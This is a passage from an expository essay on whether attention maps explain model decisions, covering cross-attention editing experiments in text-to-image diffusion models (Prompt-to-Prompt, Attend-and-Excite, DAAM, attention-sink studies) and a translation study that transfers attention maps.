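Alternative maps matter for judging whether the decision depended on the bright position, but only those in which that position loses its weight. The most relevant one is the map the model itself would produce without that position. Suppose the scaled scores in the example are 0, 0 and 10. The third position gets a weight of 0.9999, and the head retrieves (2, 2). If the model can't use that position, softmax gives the other two half the weight each, and the head retrieves (2, 2) again. Now suppose the scores are 2, 0 and 10. The third position's weight is 0.9996, so nobody could tell this map from the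 first by looking at it. But without that position the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the head retrieves (3.52, 0.48), which could well lead to a different word.

The argument for attention maps therefore doesn't need the fifth premise in its original form. The other four premises are enough to claim that the bright region supplied what the decoder used. To claim that the decision depended on that region, the argument needs a narrower premise, that taking the weight off the region would have changed the output. Moradi and colleagues tested almost exactly this in a translator. When they removed the largest weight, the output changed for 85% of content words and 48% of function words, so the narrower premise held for most content words but only about half of function words.

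Wiegreffe and Pinter also offer a different defence, which is that some researchers define an explanation as a plausible account of a decision, whether or not it is faithful. By that definition, several conflicting explanations can be acceptable. This defence is consistent, but anyone who relies on it gives up the claim that the bright region drove the decision.

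## What changes when a map is edited on purpose

Shuffling a translation model's attention weights ruins the translation, but so would almost any other damage to the network. A more informative test is to predict a particular change in the output, set the weights accordingly and check whether it appears. If raising the weight on "snowy" in an image generator's prompt puts more snow on a mountain, the weights affect the output in the way the map suggests.

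Researchers have mostly edited cross-attention maps in text-to-image generators, because it is easy to see where a picture has changed. The best-known results come from models of 2022 and 2023, such as Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

### Picture locations as queries

These generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each of, say, 50 steps until a picture remains. A text encoder first turns the prompt into one vector per token. At every step, a network called a U-Net, which serves as the decoder, estimates the remaining noise. In its cross-attention layers, the queries come from locations in the unfinished picture, and the keys and values come from the prompt's token vectors.

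At each location, the weights over the prompt's tokens add up to 1. A map for the word "dog" contains the weight on "dog" at every location. On a 16 by 16 grid, the 256 weights come from separate softmax calculations, so their sum can be anywhere between 0 and 256. A word can therefore have hardly any weight anywhere, unlike in translation and detection, where a map's weights always add up to 1.

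The starting noise depends on a random seed. Researchers keep the seed the same before and after an edit, so that any difference in the picture comes from the edit.

### Reusing maps to keep a layout

Even with the same seed, changing "lemon cake" to "pumpkin cake" produces a completely different composition. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, found a way to keep the original layout in Imagen:

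1. Start two runs from the same noise, one with the old prompt and one with the new.
2. At each step, save the attention weights from the old prompt's run.
3. In the new prompt's run, replace the weights with the saved ones.
4. Multiply the saved weights by the new prompt's values and carry on.

Suppose one location in the original picture gives 0.7 of its weight to "lemon" and 0.3 to "cake", and the values are (4, 0) for "lemon", (0, 4) for "pumpkin" and (2, 2) for "cake". The location originally retrieves (3.4, 0.6). If "pumpkin" replaces "lemon" and the weights stay the same, it retrieves (0.6, 3.4), because the 0.7 weight now applies to the value for "pumpkin".

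The pictures change as we would expect from this arithmetic. The cake keeps its shape and position, and the lemons in the background turn into pumpkins. When Hertz and colleagues reused only the maps for the word "butterfly", the butterfly stayed the same while its surroundings changed.

The weights affect where things go, and both the weights and the values affect what those things are. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in the prompt and reused the old maps at every step, the model still drew a bicycle. They got a car by reusing the maps only in the early steps, which settle the composition, and letting the model compute its own weights afterwards.

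*Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (2024) offers an explanation. Classifiers trained only on the attention maps identified colours and animals with high accuracy, so the maps contain information about what the model is generating. Replacing the maps in all layers gave the worst edits.

Hertz and colleagues' method can also strengthen or weaken a single word's effect by multiplying its attention weights by a number between −2 and 2. Raising the weight of "snowy" in "snowy mountain" adds snow, and lowering it removes some. The other words' weights don't change, so the weights no longer sum to 1. If "snowy" has a weight of 0.6 at some location, doubling it brings the total to 1.6, and multiplying it by −2 brings the total to −0.8. Softmax can't produce either total, so training never exposed the U-Net to such blends. Mild scaling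 is therefore better evidence about the model's normal behaviour than extreme scaling.

These edits are good evidence that cross-attention weights can control a picture's layout. It is less clear how reliably the weights do so, because Hertz and colleagues present example pictures rather than success rates.

### Restoring a missing object

Stable Diffusion sometimes leaves out an object that the prompt asks for. Asked for a cat and a frog, it may draw only the cat. *Attend-and-Excite* (Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues, 2023) calls this "catastrophic neglect" and corrects it by raising the missing word's attention weights during generation.

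Their method works during the first 25 of 50 steps. It averages the weights of all heads in the layers with a 16-by-16 grid, drops the token that marks the start of the text, which always gets a large weight, and rescales the rest. It then blurs each object's map slightly, finds the highest weight in it, and computes a loss:

loss = 1 − highest weight of the most neglected object

If the highest weight is 0.7 for "cat" and 0.1 for "frog", the loss is 0.9. The method calculates how small changes to the unfinished picture would affect this loss and shifts the picture in the direction that lowers it. At three points it repeats the shift, up to 20 times, until every object reaches a minimum weight. The minimum is 0.05 at the start, 0.5 after 10 steps and 0.8 after 20.

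Chefer and colleagues showed 65 people sets of pictures from four methods and asked which set best matched the prompt. For prompts with two animals, Attend-and-Excite got 91% of the votes and unmodified Stable Diffusion got 2%. The shares were 78% and 14% for prompts with an animal and an object, and 77% and 6% for prompts with two objects.

This doesn't show that the higher weights brought the frog back. The method changes the weights only indirectly, by changing the unfinished picture. The changed picture produces different queries and so different weights, but it also passes through every other part of the U-Net. The frog may appear because the noise now looks slightly more like a frog, with the higher weight as a side effect.

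Chefer and colleagues also tried scaling the weights directly, as in Prompt-to-Prompt, but this often failed to restore the missing object. They argue that scaling strengthens a word only where it already has some weight, and a missing object has no place in the picture. If "frog" has a weight of 0.01 everywhere, doubling it gives 0.02 everywhere, which still gives the model no particular location for the frog. A fairer test would be to save the weights from a successful Attend-and-Excite run and use them in a run with the original noise. If the frog appeared, the weights alone would be enough to produce it.

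A high weight also doesn't guarantee a complete object. Without the blurring, the method sometimes reached its target by giving "crown" a very high weight on a small patch of a rabbit's head, but no full crown appeared there. In another picture, the map for "dog" was very bright over a dog-like head, but the picture didn't contain a whole dog. Blurring helps because a location then needs bright neighbours to score highly.

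When the model leaves out the frog, the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant parts of the picture. Chefer and colleagues call such maps misleading, and regard the maps as faithful once their method has restored the frog and the bright region covers it. But covering the frog makes a map plausible, not necessarily faithful. The scattered map may also have been faithful, if it correctly showed that no location took much from "frog". A viewer would need the unscaled weights to see this.

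### Words split into pieces

Editing a word's weights also requires knowing which token contains its meaning. Stable Diffusion's text encoder splits "sombrero" into "som" and "brero", and Chefer and colleagues found that "brero" gets most of the weight, so they had to find the dominant token before strengthening the word.

*Follow the Flow* (2025) generated pictures from some of a prompt's encoded tokens while masking the others. The word "pelican" was split into the tokens "pe", "lic" and "an", and only "lic" represented the bird. An attention map for "pe" could therefore show its weights correctly and still reveal little about the pelican.

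The text encoder also moves information between words, so in "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the vector for "cat" includes information from "blue". Chefer and colleagues think this is why restoring a neglected object often also corrects its colour, although their method only raises the weight of the noun.

### Word-by-word heat maps

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, turned the weights into one heat map per word. Their method, DAAM, enlarges a word's maps from every head, layer and step to the size of the picture and adds them up:

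heat at a pixel = sum over steps, layers and heads of the word's enlarged weight at that pixel

They turned the heat map into an outline by keeping every pixel with at least 40% of the map's maximum heat. They scored each outline against a hand-drawn one by dividing the area that both cover by the area that either covers. If the hand-drawn outline has 60 pixels, DAAM's has 50 and 40 are in both, the score is 40/70, or 57%.

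Tang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with their nouns swapped around. The table shows average scores in percent for objects in 80 common categories:

| Method | Ordinary captions | Swapped nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 42.9 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.8 |
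| Mask2Former, trained on human outlines | 84.0 | 80.0 |

DAAM had an advantage over STEGO because it used the prompt, but its score is still high for weights that nobody trained to outline anything. Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps for several parts of speech. Adjectives, verbs and nouns scored around "good", and numerals and adverbs closer to "fair". Both tests measure plausibility, which Tang and colleagues say was their aim for the ratings.

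Their experiment with adjectives tests influence more directly. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" but kept all the cross-attention weights fixed, as in Prompt-to-Prompt. The shed changed too, becoming grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Because the weights were identical, the differences must have come from the new values. The original heat map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel, which correctly suggested that the adjective would affect the shed. Someone who expected "rusty" to apply only to the shovel would have rated that map as poor.

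Tang and colleagues also found that when the maps for two nouns overlap a lot, the model often fails to draw both objects. In 1,000 prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra", both objects appeared in 72% to 78% of pictures with little overlap, but in only 10% to 36% of those with a lot. This doesn't establish that overlap causes the failure, because if the model draws one animal that is part giraffe and part zebra, both words' maps will fall on it. A better test would be to separate the maps and check whether the second animal appears.

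DAAM counts all heads equally. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) instead measures how strongly each head responds to a concept and uses this to choose which maps to combine.

### Removing words and suppressing tokens

Maliha and Hougen (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, change the prompt instead of the weights. They record Stable Diffusion's cross-attention for every word, remove one word and generate the picture again with the same seed. For each head, they compute a "spike score", which measures how far the distribution of the tokens' contributions has shifted. They use the score to find the heads and parts of the U-Net where removing the word made the most difference. They report that heads specialise and that their roles vary over the denoising steps.

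Removing a word from the prompt is a good way to see how it affects the picture, but it doesn't isolate the attention weights. Deleting "blue" from "a blue cat" removes a key and a value, redistributes the weight among the remaining tokens and changes the encoder's vector for "cat". A head can also get a high spike score because earlier steps have already changed the picture, which gives the head different queries. The score therefore shows where the effect of the removal appears, and switching off the high-scoring heads would help to show whether they caused it.

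Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, tested Stable Diffusion 3 using 553 prompts. At each step, they found the tokens that received the most attention and suppressed either their scores or their values. Suppressing the top token, or even ten or more, did not make the pictures match their prompts any worse. But it changed the pictures about six times as much as suppressing the same number of random tokens.

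So the most-attended tokens affected the picture, but not whether it matched the prompt. The same large weight may help explain why the picture contains a dog but not why it has its composition, or the reverse. Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint self-attention, but Wu and Summa found supporting evidence in SDXL, an earlier model with cross-attention.

Other researchers look for a prompt's meaning in what the heads copy. In *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Bae, Jo and colleagues analysed the value and output matrices of cross-attention heads and found that concepts occupy a few directions in those matrices.

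### Giving one translator another's maps

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* used importance maps from two trained translation models, Marian-MT and the larger mBART, to guide new ones. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues trained new models of 74 million parameters on 220,000 sentence pairs per language. They combined the maps with the new models' attention scores before softmax, trying addition, multiplication, averaging and replacement.

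The table shows BLEU for translation into English with one kind of map, Marian-MT's own cross-attention weights averaged over heads and layers:

| Source language | No map | Encoder, multiplied | Encoder, replaced | Cross-attention, multiplied | Cross-attention, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25.8 | 45.8 | 40.2 | 25.6 | 15.7 |
| French | 27.0 | 55.8 | 44.4 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Arabic | 40.7 | 66.4 | 60.2 | 26.3 | 13.7 |

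The gains in the encoder are very large, but they don't mean the new models became better translators. Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map from the source sentence and its correct translation and supplied it during testing as well, so the map contains hints about the answer, such as its length and word order. They acknowledge this and use the scores only to compare types of map. Random maps lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points and diagonal ones by 3 to 4, so the gains depended on what the maps contained.

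It is also odd to use these maps in the encoder, because they link source words to words of the translation, not to one another. The new encoder probably learned to extract information from the maps rather than to attend where the old model had attended. The gains show that the maps contain a lot of information about the translation, but not that they explain how the original model produced it.

The losses in cross-attention are just as hard to interpret. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the map's rows stop matching the output once the new model chooses different words. If the correct translation begins "In my opinion" and the model begins "I think", the third row of the map belongs to "opinion", but the model is choosing the word after "I think". Every later row may also be wrong. Giving the decoder the correct prefix at each step would test this explanation.

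The way Nourbakhsh and colleagues replaced the scores also spreads attention over the whole sentence, however sharp the original map was. They rescaled every map to values between 0 and 1 and then applied softmax, so a score of 1 gets only 2.718 times the weight of a score of 0. In a sentence of 30 tokens, no token can get more than 8.6% of the weight. Equal weights had already done serious harm in recurrent translation models, so the low scores after the replacement are weak evidence about whether the maps were faithful.

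Such flat weights seem to harm the encoder much less, which fits earlier evidence that fixed patterns can replace its self-attention. Multiplying cross-attention scores by maps from integrated gradients raised BLEU by 4.7 points for French and 2.6 for German, but lowered it by 11.2 for Arabic.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also trained a separate Transformer to reproduce each kind of map. The better it predicted a map's three highest-scoring source words, the more useful that kind of map tended to be to the new translators, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. A map may therefore do well in this test because a Transformer can learn it easily, whether or not it is faithful to the model it came from.

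### Controlling an output and explaining it

An edit to the attention weights that adds something to the output shows that the weights can produce it, but not that they caused the unedited output. For example, even if higher weights put a missing frog in the picture, low weights may not be why it was missing. The starting noise may have favoured a picture with one animal, and the low weights may have followed from that.

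Lowering a weight in the run that produced the output is more informative. If the snow thins when the weight of "snowy" falls slightly, the snow in the original picture depended on that weight. The reductions in Prompt-to-Prompt come closest to this test, especially when small. Attend-and-Excite limits the number of shifts because too many can push the unfinished picture outside the range the model learned, which makes the result incoherent. It also stops shifting halfway through generation because later shifts add visible flaws.

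Many features of a picture don't correspond to any word in the prompt. If the prompt asks for "a dog", the model still has to choose a breed. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* argues that the model may determine these features differently from those the prompt specifies, so experiments that edit the prompt's influence may miss them. For example, raising the weight of "dog" could make the dog more prominent without revealing why the model drew a poodle.

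It is also uncertain how far the results apply to newer generators. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) describes cross-attention as well studied in U-Nets but still an open area in diffusion Transformers. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues penalised attention scores, substituted values and removed heads in newer models, including FLUX.1. In the diffusion models they tested, attention concentrates near the boundary between text and image tokens and in the corners of the picture. Bright spots there could reflect a token's position rather than the content of the prompt.
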